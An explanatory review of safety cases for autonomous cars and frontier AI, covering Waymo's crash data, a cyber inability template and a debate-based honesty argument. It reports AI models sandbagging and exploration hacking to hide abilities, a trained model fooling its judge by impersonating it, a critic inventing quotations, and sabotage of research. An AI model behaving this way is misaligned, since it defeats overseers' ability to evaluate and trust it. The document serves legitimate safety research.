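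UL 4600 does not set a maximum number of deaths per mile, or any other limit on risk, and it does not require a minimum number of test miles. The developer has to say how much risk is acceptable and defend the answer. One limit could hardly suit both a robotaxi and a mining truck in a fenced quarry, and Kalra and Paddock's figures show that no developer could demonstrate before release that it had met a limit on deaths per mile. But because developers choose their own limits, two companies could both conform to the standard while accepting quite different risks. Conformity shows that the argument covers what it should and is coherent, but whether the risk is low enough for the public is a separate decision.

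The third edition of UL 4600, published in March 2023, is current. It added self-driving trucks to the standard's scope, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

### Waymo's safety case and its crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has published its approach to building a safety case and its criteria for releasing software, but these are not the full case with its evidence. The top claim is "absence of unreasonable risk", a definition of safety used across the industry. Waymo (2023) divides hazards into three categories: architectural hazards, such as a failed sensor; behavioural hazards, in which the car makes a poor driving decision; and hazards from running the service day to day. Separating behaviour from equipment is useful because a car can crash even when every part works as designed.

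"Unreasonable" needs a definition before anyone can check the claim. Waymo (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria for deciding whether the system is ready for the road, along with the governance structure for that decision. Waymo has to apply these criteria before release, using simulation, closed-course tests and earlier driving on public roads. After release, the crash record shows whether its predictions were right.

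The latest peer-reviewed paper listed on Waymo's data page is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covers 56.7 million miles with no human driver. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crashes with human crash rates that they derived from police reports and local mileage. The trade site eWeek, in *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments*, reports the main results as 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes and 96 per cent fewer crashes at intersections.

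Waymo has since used the same methods to extend the comparison to the 271.3 million miles it had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. There were about three crashes in the second group, while the human rate would have produced about 58, a difference far too large to be explained by chance.

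The total is also very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it does not demonstrate what they described. Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries, and the 275 million applies only to a record with no deaths. That figure also uses a national death rate that includes highways and country roads. Only about three deaths would be expected at that rate, so even a record with none would be weak evidence of how much safer the cars are. The evidence on deaths is therefore still limited, although the evidence on injuries is strong.

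The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has independently checked part of Waymo's record. It examined crashes from 2021 to 2024, leaving out duplicate reports and bumps too minor for a human driver to report. It found in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers, counting the kind that people report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. The analysis covered only 64 driverless crashes over about 50 million miles.

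Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, raises a doubt about the injury figures. About half of driverless crashes in the federal data happened with no passenger in the automated car, so it had no occupants to injure. Among the crashes Jang compared, 28 per cent of the driverless ones caused an injury, against 66 per cent of those with human drivers. Empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of that gap, and that share reflects fewer people at risk rather than better driving.

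Other findings by Jang favour the cars. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front, while for human drivers the two were equally common. Abrupt braking by the automated cars could exaggerate this difference, although Jang saw no sign of it in the data. Jang used structured data on where the vehicles made contact to determine which one struck the other. When a language model read the operators' written accounts instead, it identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the contact data showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle. Developers' own descriptions are likely to have a similar slant elsewhere.

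Waymo uses the crash record to check its method for deciding whether a new release is safe enough, not to make the decision itself. It argues that good results also support using the same method in new places. That is reasonable, but the support is limited. If each of the five cities in Waymo's data counts as one success, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of 6/7, or about 86 per cent, that the next city will be a success too. None of the five gets much snow, so the formula may overestimate the probability for a city that does.

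Quartz (2026) reported a total of over 220 million miles in March, so Waymo's fleet drove roughly 50 million miles in the following three months. Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet would have needed more than two years to drive that far. But Waymo drove those miles after it had opened the service to the public. It started in Phoenix in 2020 and added cities one at a time, an approach much like the pilot studies that Kalra and Paddock recommended.

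### Where general-purpose AI differs

Waymo's cars perform one task, driving, on mapped roads in specific cities where people also drive. Researchers can therefore sample from a defined set of conditions and compare the cars' crash rate with that of human drivers. A general-purpose AI model writes code, answers medical questions and operates other software for millions of people, often in ways its developer did not foresee. Nobody has a list of those uses from which to draw a representative test, and for many of them nobody has measured how often a person doing the same work causes harm.

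Crashes are also frequent, visible and mostly limited in scale. Human drivers crash often enough that a large fleet can show a difference within months, and American law requires operators to report their crashes. But only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. Harm from an AI model can be much harder to notice. A flaw that a model leaves in a program may cause damage years later, and people may never trace the damage to the model.

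The harms that most concern AI developers are even rarer and far larger. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative limit for catastrophes of one in ten million per year. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating that limit would take 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe. A developer also could not learn from a few early failures, as a taxi company can from minor collisions. It therefore has to support the limit with something other than a clean record, such as evidence that the model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe.

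## The UK cyber template: arguing that a model is not capable enough to do harm

A developer that says its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe is making an inability argument. This is one of four kinds of argument that Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, proposed as building blocks for AI safety cases. The developer claims that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even if nobody restricted it. The other three kinds are for models that do have the ability:

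- A control argument claims that monitoring, isolation or other restrictions would stop the model from causing harm.
- A trustworthiness argument claims that the model would not cause harm even though it could, for example because it is honest.
- A deference argument relies on trustworthy AI advisers that can judge the safety of other AI systems at least as well as people can.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to start with inability and move through control, trustworthiness and deference, in that order, as models became more powerful. They also gave inability arguments a standard structure of six statements, all of which have to be true:

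1. A red team has identified strategies that users or the model could pursue to cause the harm.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, and a model that fails them could not carry out those strategies.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after testers fine-tune it (train it further) to pass them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably draws out whatever relevant abilities the model has.
5. The model will go on failing for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or people modify it.
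6. The red team is nearly as good at finding strategies as the people who would misuse the model.

They thought the sixth could be difficult to justify. Users can build software, known as scaffolding, that gives a model tools and lets it work through many steps, and a red team is unlikely to find the best scaffolding for every task.

### Choosing the attackers

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out a detailed argument that a model is not capable enough to do harm through cyberattacks. They came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the British institute now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). They chose to argue from inability because it is the simplest kind of argument and developers were already relying on it, often without spelling it out. The template is a proof of concept and does not describe an actual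 model.

The top claim is that releasing the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues did not define "unacceptable" with a number, because they thought nobody could yet reliably connect test scores to a numerical limit on risk.

The template then divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Every attack is one or the other, so this step is deductive. For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's example, a "technical non-expert" uses the AI system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer must examine at least the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated abilities. If the system cannot help with these, it probably cannot help with harder ones. This assumes that tasks that are easy for people are also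 easy for AI systems, which is often untrue.

Nobody can test a model's ability to carry out attacks that nobody has thought of, so the developer promises to monitor for novel attacks, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the system offline in an emergency. This part of the template relies on responding to attacks that the model has already made possible, so it is not really an inability argument.

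The strongest defeater here is that a novel attack could do its damage before the developer notices and responds. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot take the model offline, because other people have copies. Goemans and colleagues add that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

The template also assumes that a person directs the attack. It leaves AI systems that attack on their own for later research and calls such abilities speculative, a description that is harder to defend after OpenAI's 2026 sandbox escape.

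### Choosing the tasks

The next step replaces the risk model with tasks that testers can score. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the player must find text hidden in a target system. One set tests whether the AI system can discover vulnerabilities, and another whether it can exploit them. The threshold is the performance of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the attacker one level above the non-expert. The claim fails if the system can raise a non-expert to that level.

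To set the threshold, the developer needs to know how well real non-experts and apprentices do without the system. Experiments are the best way to find out, but volunteers may be less determined than criminals.

An inability argument treats a model's failure on tests as evidence that it lacks an ability, so a test that is too hard makes the model look safe. Commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly. Outside reviewers can check for that, so a more serious defeater is that scores on separate tasks may not capture what a person and a model can do together. A model that gets stuck halfway through every challenge would score zero, but a non-expert might need help with only the first half.

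### Drawing out the model's abilities

Finally, the developer runs the tests. It can let the system attempt the tasks alone, let an evaluator oversee it and give hints, or measure how much the system helps human volunteers. The evidence is a result such as "the system did not score higher than the apprentice baseline".

The strongest defeater at this step is underelicitation, where the model has an ability that the testers failed to draw out, usually because they did not try hard enough. Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving the prompts, tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning until further work brings little improvement. Even then, a government with a private database of vulnerabilities might fine-tune the model better than the testers can. The template therefore sets the threshold well below the dangerous level, so that an unexpected improvement does not immediately make the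 model dangerous.

This defeater is no longer only theoretical. Tests usually limit how many tokens (small pieces of text) an agent may process. Until late 2025 this made little difference, because most models got stuck early and a larger token budget rarely helped. AISI, working with the security company Irregular, then found that recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger on cyber tasks. A low score may therefore show only that the test reached its token limit before the model had finished, and a well-funded attacker could let the model run for longer.

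A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This requires some evaluation awareness, meaning the ability to recognise a test. The template's main defence is to fine-tune the model on correct solutions, on the theory that a model could not keep hiding an ability that training rewards it for showing. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail if the solutions do not suit the way the model would do the task. They considered sandbagging very unlikely in 2024 models.

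### Assurance 2.0

Reviewers need a standard for judging a completed version of this template. Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, which recommends side claims and countercases. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed the method in 2020, partly because they had seen existing assurance cases "floundering" when applied to autonomous systems that use machine learning.

Barrett and colleagues illustrate a deductive step by expanding the template's treatment of novel attacks. In their hypothetical version, the developer detects any novel attack within one day, revises the safety case within five more, and takes the system offline within another day. These limits imply that the whole process takes at most seven days only if each stage starts as soon as the previous one ends. That condition is the side claim, and it might fail if an attack began on a holiday weekend.

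Evidence needs different treatment, because logic cannot determine how persuasive a test is. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, ask developers to separate a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". In their example from the Second World War, American analysts counted bullet holes in returning aircraft and found more per square foot in the fuselage than in the engines. This was not a good reason to add armour to the fuselage, because the analysts had seen only the aircraft that survived. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that those hit in the engines had not come back. In the cyber template, the developer measures a score, but the useful claim is that the model cannot help an attacker. A score obtained with weak prompts is poor support for that claim.

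Bloomfield and Rushby also show what kind of extra evidence is worth collecting. If *c* is the claim, *e*₁ the existing evidence and *e*₂ the new evidence, then

P(*c* | *e*₁ and *e*₂) / P(*c* | *e*₁) = P(*e*₂ | *c* and *e*₁) / P(*e*₂ | *e*₁).

The left side is the factor by which the new evidence raises confidence. It is largest when the new result would be likely if the claim were true but unlikely otherwise. Suppose a developer is 80 per cent confident after one set of tests and runs a second, similar set. The probability of a low score is 98 per cent if the model is incapable and perhaps 90 per cent if it is capable, because the same weak prompts would lower a capable model's scores on both sets. A low score then raises confidence only to 81 per cent. If the developer instead runs a trial with human volunteers, in which a capable model would do badly only 30 per cent of the time, a poor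 result raises confidence to 93 per cent.

In Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it affects unsupported, along with every claim above it. The published template lists eight defeaters without resolving them, so a developer that only filled in its test scores would not meet the standard. Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders join the search for defeaters, much as a prosecutor tests the defence's arguments. They cite an outside review that found a risk of inadvertent launch in a missile defence system.

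Before accepting a residual doubt, the developer has to assess the risk it poses. This is difficult when the doubt is whether monitoring would catch a novel cyberattack, because the developer has to estimate the damage from an attack that nobody can yet describe. Barrett and colleagues found no method for this in Assurance 2.0 and suggested putting more effort into making society and its systems resilient.

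Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 account concerns conventional systems, such as flight controls, and calls for "near-complete understanding of how the given system works". Nobody has that understanding of a large AI model. An inability argument partly avoids this problem, because testers can observe a model's failure without knowing its cause. But they need to know the cause to be sure that better prompting would not help.

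### Putting numbers on the argument

Suppose a developer is 95 per cent confident in each of the six statements in Clymer and colleagues' standard structure. Its confidence that all six are true depends on how the doubts are related:

- If the statements are independent, the answer is 0.95⁶, or about 73.5 per cent.
- At worst, the doubts never overlap, so that at most one statement is false at a time. The six doubts of 5 per cent then add up to 30 per cent, which leaves 70 per cent.
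- At best, the doubts overlap completely, so that the statements are all true or all false together. The answer is then 95 per cent.

(Adding the doubts gives the exact total only if no two of them can hold at once. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly give the condition as independence.) A poor red team would both miss attack strategies and design poor proxy tasks, so some of the doubts overlap and the figure is probably above 73.5 per cent. But it cannot exceed 95 per cent, however well the developer understands these connections.

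Barrett and colleagues also tried lower figures on their seven-day fragment, giving each of the seven components an invented confidence between 60 and 90 per cent. Multiplying these gave 17 per cent for the whole fragment. The more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gave zero because they totalled 150 per cent.

The calculation was more useful for comparing doubts. One doubt was that novel attacks sometimes go undetected for weeks, and another was that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. With the invented figures, disproving the first would raise confidence from 17 to 25 per cent, but disproving the second would raise it only to 20 per cent. A developer with limited time might therefore address the doubt about detection first.

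They also needed a way to estimate the probability that each of the template's eight defeaters was correct. Having no human experts available, they asked 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies gave estimates, saw a summary of the others' answers and tried again, for up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known, this panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's users. It gave these estimates for the template:

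| Defeater | Estimated probability that it is correct |
|---|---|
| Attackers have better data for fine-tuning than the testers | 73% |
| Novel attacks do damage faster than monitoring can respond | 71% |
| Serious attack methods stay secret | 69% |
| Combined scores miss real abilities | 68% |
| Developers have incentives not to shut the system down | 67% |
| Evaluators choose tasks the model does badly | 66% |
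| Testers cannot see how others have enhanced similar models | 62% |
| The model schemes and hides its abilities despite fine-tuning | 19% |

If the eight were independent, the probability that all are wrong would be about one in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues expected a real developer to remove or reduce most of them with further work.

The individual figures deserve little trust. Repeated runs of the panel differed by only a few percentage points, which Barrett and colleagues count in its favour, but 50 copies of one model share the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes. Some of the defeaters are also too vague for a probability to mean much. For example, some attack methods surely stay secret, but this matters only if one of them would change the list of risk models.

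Barrett and colleagues concluded that overall confidence in a completed version of the template could easily fall to zero under these methods. They agreed with Bloomfield and Rushby that the numbers are better for comparing arguments than for deciding whether one is good enough. They thought it more realistic for developers and regulators to aim for a detailed shared understanding of the risks. They still recommended the rest of Assurance 2.0, because looking for doubts improves the safety case.

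### Graydon and Holloway's objection

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), the review of 12 methods of calculating confidence by NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway, raises a more general objection. It reports little evidence that any proposed method would give trustworthy results when working safety engineers used it. The methods' inventors usually presented one example with a plausible answer instead of running experiments or studying past projects. Graydon and Holloway exposed flaws in the methods by altering such examples.

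In one of their examples, a claim rests on about 20 others, one of them very doubtful. Many methods still give high confidence overall, because the strong claims outweigh the weak one. In another, a system is safe if engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. Reducing confidence in the list's completeness from 99.9 to 0.01 per cent should destroy the argument, but under one method confidence in safety fell only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent.

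Multiplying confidences avoids both errors but creates another. Every additional claim lowers the result, so a thorough safety case scores worse than a careless one, and a developer can raise the score by leaving out an assumption.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts for general use, but consider these methods right for Barrett and colleagues' fragment, where every stage has to work. They now choose the calculation according to how the claims support the conclusion. For example, if two independent kinds of evidence support the same claim, they multiply the doubts, so doubts of 5 and 10 per cent become 0.5 per cent, giving 99.5 per cent confidence. If the developer is only 90 per cent sure that the two kinds of evidence are independent and sufficient, confidence drops to about 89.5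 per cent.

They reply to Graydon and Holloway that reviewers should calculate confidence only after judging the argument sound. A reviewer would reject an argument with one very doubtful claim before doing any arithmetic. This answers the extreme examples, but it leaves the important decision to human judgement, and the numbers can't show whether that judgement was right. Practitioners seem to share the doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and only one positively.

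### How improving models end the argument

In an inability argument, the model's level of ability matters far more than the choice of formula, and that level has risen quickly since the template appeared in November 2024. The template uses apprentice level as its threshold. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AI models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks just over 10 per cent of the time in early 2024 and 50 per cent by late 2025.

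AISI also measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, judged by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had reduced that estimate to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth in a year instead of nearly threefold. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then considerably exceeded even the faster trend. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested models with the help of ten security professionals, reached a similar estimate of 5.7 months for the period since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

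AISI warns that these curves describe past results and do not predict future ones, but they give a rough idea of how long an inability argument lasts. Suppose a developer's best model can handle tasks a quarter as long as those the developer considers dangerous, which puts it two doublings away from the limit. The developer would need a different argument after 16 months at the older rate, or after just over nine months at the newer rate.

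This argument no longer works for some models. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored close to 100 per cent in AISI's evaluations and were beginning to exceed what the tests could measure. A newer version of Claude Mythos became the first model to complete all of AISI's simulated attacks, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. A developer could object that real networks are harder to attack than simulated ones, but it would then have to build more realistic tests and show that the model fails them.

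The argument can also become outdated even if the model has not changed. The developer's tests show what the model could do with the scaffolding and token budget available at the time, and users may later have better scaffolding and more money. A safety case that relies on inability therefore needs a date by which the developer must repeat the tests.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can switch to a control argument when this happens. That is much harder for a developer that publishes the weights, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on AISI's shorter cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, and about as well on longer simulated attacks as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. That put open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed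 ones, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

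## The debate proposal: arguing that a capable system is honest

Once a model is too capable for an inability argument, its developer can make a control argument or try to show that the model is trustworthy. In the debate proposal, the developer tries to show trustworthiness by training the model to be honest and arguing that the training worked.

Honesty is hard to check when people cannot follow a model's work. Suppose an AI company asks an agent to compare two training methods, and twelve hours later the agent returns a paper that would have taken a researcher one to two weeks. If the paper contains a false result, a reviewer may have to repeat much of the research to find it.

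The same difficulty affects training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns the most reward. When people or other AI models judge the attempts, they can only reward what looks right to them. If they cannot tell a correct paper from a merely convincing one, the model learns to write convincing papers.

### Two debaters and a judge

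In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other. One system defends an answer and the other attacks it. A judge, who can be a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, which is meant to make telling the truth the easiest way to win.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how debate could work for a large change to a company's software. One system writes the code, and its critic claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step. The critic disputes a step that calls a library, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version of the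 library. A person can quickly check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

A dishonest debater can defeat this process with an obfuscated argument. The debater breaks an easy question into claims so difficult that neither system can find the false one, even if both know it exists. The critic then has no specific mistake to show the judge, so the false answer goes unrefuted. This problem appeared in early experiments with human debaters.

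### The 2025 sketch

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe how a developer might use debate training in a safety case. They call it a sketch because many details are hypothetical and some of the evidence does not exist yet.

Their example is an agent that does AI research inside an AI company. It works for a fixed period in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a paper, after which staff reset the data centre. A separate copy of the model advises researchers but cannot run code, and it would need its own safety argument. The sketch concentrates on the danger that the agent sabotages research, for example by faking data or hiding a bug. It makes four main claims:

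1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays the game well gives correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the system is in use.
4. The setting is one in which that many errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The argument works only if all four are true. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so a true but misleading statement counts as honest. They did not think anyone could make a strong argument of this kind with the techniques available in 2025.

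### Learning to play well

The first claim is that training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither debater could do better by changing its own. Training can instead settle on a local equilibrium, where small changes do not help but a large one would.

It is possible to prove mathematically that good strategies exist, and to see from training curves that a system has stopped improving, but it is much harder to show that the system has settled on one of those strategies. Buhl and colleagues point out that algorithms can efficiently solve simple games of this type, where every situation can be listed in a table. There are too many possible debates to list, and it is uncertain whether neural network training methods would find the same solution in a realistic time.

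The best evidence so far is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), in which Google DeepMind researchers trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In one version, the model solved each problem and the judge assessed the solution. In the other, the same model also played a critic, which attacked the solution before the judge decided. The researchers knew the right answers but did not use them to train either version.

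Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge, for example by adding comments that impersonated the judge. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without one, and stayed close to its peak. Training on the right answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the right answers.

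Debate training can therefore be stable, at least in mathematics. But accuracy levelled off about 40 per cent of the way through training, and Kenton and colleagues do not know why it stopped short of what the model could achieve. Training may not have found the best strategies, which would count against the first claim, or the best strategies against this judge may have included some wrong answers, which would count against the second.

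### Strategies the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model tries. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines the term as a model strategically altering what it tries during training in order to influence the result.

Suppose an honest counterargument would win 90 per cent of debates, while the evasive one a model normally uses wins 60 per cent. If the model uses the honest one only once in a million debates and training lasts for 100,000 debates, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the model never uses it in training. The model's success rate then stays at 60 per cent, and its training curve looks the same as if it had nothing left to learn. The developer would wrongly conclude that the model had reached equilibrium and was therefore honest.

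The sketch therefore requires "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards by avoiding some strategies. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to get this evidence and call this a major gap. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it was not avoiding much better strategies.

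Jang and colleagues built models that deliberately underperformed on some biosecurity and AI research tasks. The models resisted reinforcement learning on those tasks but still performed well on others. Monitoring could detect them, and fine-tuning on examples of good work quickly restored the hidden abilities. Today's leading models sometimes reason about holding back when they know enough about their training, but they are less likely to act on it.

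Brown, Kirch and colleagues studied the problem in debates between small models, and found that weaker judges and longer debates slowed the correction of bad behaviour. In one experiment, they told debaters to give wrong answers on health questions only. The debaters did this clumsily, and the judges often penalised them. Their health answers still improved slowly, because what they learned from other subjects stopped carrying over to health, and only about 14 per cent of the training questions were about health. A model can therefore keep a bad habit in one area without being skilled at hiding it.

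### What the theorems prove

Nobody can directly check the second claim, that good debaters are mostly correct, on the questions that matter most, because nobody knows the answers. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with an imaginary procedure in which a judge assesses every possible line of argument and counterargument, each followed to its end. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure's answers are true.

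A theorem can support the comparison. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, a protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to handle obfuscated arguments. A prover breaks the question into smaller claims, and an estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover must then choose one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that even the prover cannot find it, the prover cannot show which of the estimator's doubts are mistaken, and so loses.

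Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can win if it has a stable way to break the question into claims it can resolve. A breakdown is stable if small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not change the answer much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. The protocol rejects some true conclusions because a prover could not find a stable argument for them, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

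An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three of its co-authors later found and fixed the error. A developer who had relied on the earlier version would have had an undiscovered defeater in the part of its safety case that seemed most certain.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since proved a stronger result with a simpler protocol. In its example, a claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it, and a debater says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so the debater has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. A critic that picks at random from the papers the debater counted as correct and supportive has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of picking a misreported one.

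The saving grows when each smaller claim depends on others. With 99 claims under each claim and three levels, the bottom level has 99³, or about 970,000, claims. A debate that follows one random path downwards still has at least a (1/4)³ = 1/64 chance of ending at a false claim. About 190 debates would therefore give a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

This fails if the debater says that only 50 of 99 papers support the claim. One misreported paper would then reverse the result, so the critic would have to check all 50. The protocol lets the critic object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error, and the debater then loses.

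In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds for every question rather than on average. Li and colleagues expect training to find such strategies more easily, which would also help the first claim. They proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, which it can consult but not examine.

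Both theorems identify winning strategies for ideal players, but they do not show that training will produce a model that uses those strategies. They also assume that the judge decides the smallest questions correctly, so the developer needs separate evidence that judges are accurate.

### Whether judges reward the truth

Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random mistakes to average out during training. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because a model can learn to exploit them.

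*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, then chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, whereas advice from a single AI did not help. This supports the second claim only weakly, since guessing would be right half the time.

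Rhetoric can also distort verdicts. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, fallacies or a strong first impression to influence the judge. These techniques shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The study kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, although training would also select for whatever sways the judge.

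Using several judges may help. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Voudouris warns in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that juries help only when their members make fairly different mistakes, and that a shared bias can make a jury worse than a single judge.

Training requires far more verdicts than people can provide, so the sketch uses AI models that simulate human judges. The evidence that debate helps AI judges is mixed. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on coding and logic problems. Debate improved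 the judges' scores by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them.

The critic's behaviour in Kenton and colleagues' experiment is harder to reconcile with the second claim. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Telling it to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because training rewarded it for attacking them. Against a weakened judge, it invented quotations. The critic and the solver were the same model with different prompts, as they are in the sketch, so debate training made the model more accurate as a solver but also taught it to bluff as a critic.

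Even in prover-estimator debate, a judge who is reliable on small claims could accept a false conclusion. A debater might use a word in one sense in one part of an argument and in another sense elsewhere. Each part would be true, and a judge who saw only one part would not notice the change in meaning.

### Keeping the system honest in use

A model might behave well only during training, or meet questions unlike any it saw there. The sketch addresses both problems by continuing to train the model while it is in use. The company holds a debate on every action the agent takes and retrains the agent regularly. Before anyone relies on the final paper, a separate checking version of the model debates the paper several times, and the company rejects it if any debate finds it false.

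This gives the agent the same incentives in deployment as in training. However, the approach cannot correct mistakes that debate fails to detect, and the agent may do some harm before the next retraining.

### How many errors the setting can tolerate

The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm one error can do. Suppose that each of the agent's actions has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being an error, and that the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run. If an error wastes half an hour of somebody's time, the company loses half an hour per run on average, which is acceptable. But the chance of at least one error in a run is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, which is intolerable if any error could be catastrophic.

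Buhl and colleagues argue that sabotaging research would take several bad actions, because a false paper has to survive repeated checks. If it took ten such errors, and errors were independent, the chance of ten or more in one run would be about one in nine million. But a misaligned agent might concentrate its errors in a few runs. If it made ten errors in every tenth run and none in the others, its average error rate would still be one in 1,000, but it could sabotage a tenth of its runs. The safety case therefore needs a limit on errors within each run, which an average error rate does not provide.

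They also suggest a general limit on the harm. Let *ρ* be the most harm that one decision can do, *k* the number of decisions between retrainings, *T* the total number of decisions and *ε* the error rate that remains after debate training. Compared with a perfectly aligned system, the total harm would then grow no faster than in proportion to

*ρk*√*T* + *ρεT*.

The first term comes from the delay before retraining and grows slowly. The second grows in proportion to the number of decisions, because more training does not remove errors the judge cannot see. Both terms stay small only if no single decision can do much harm.

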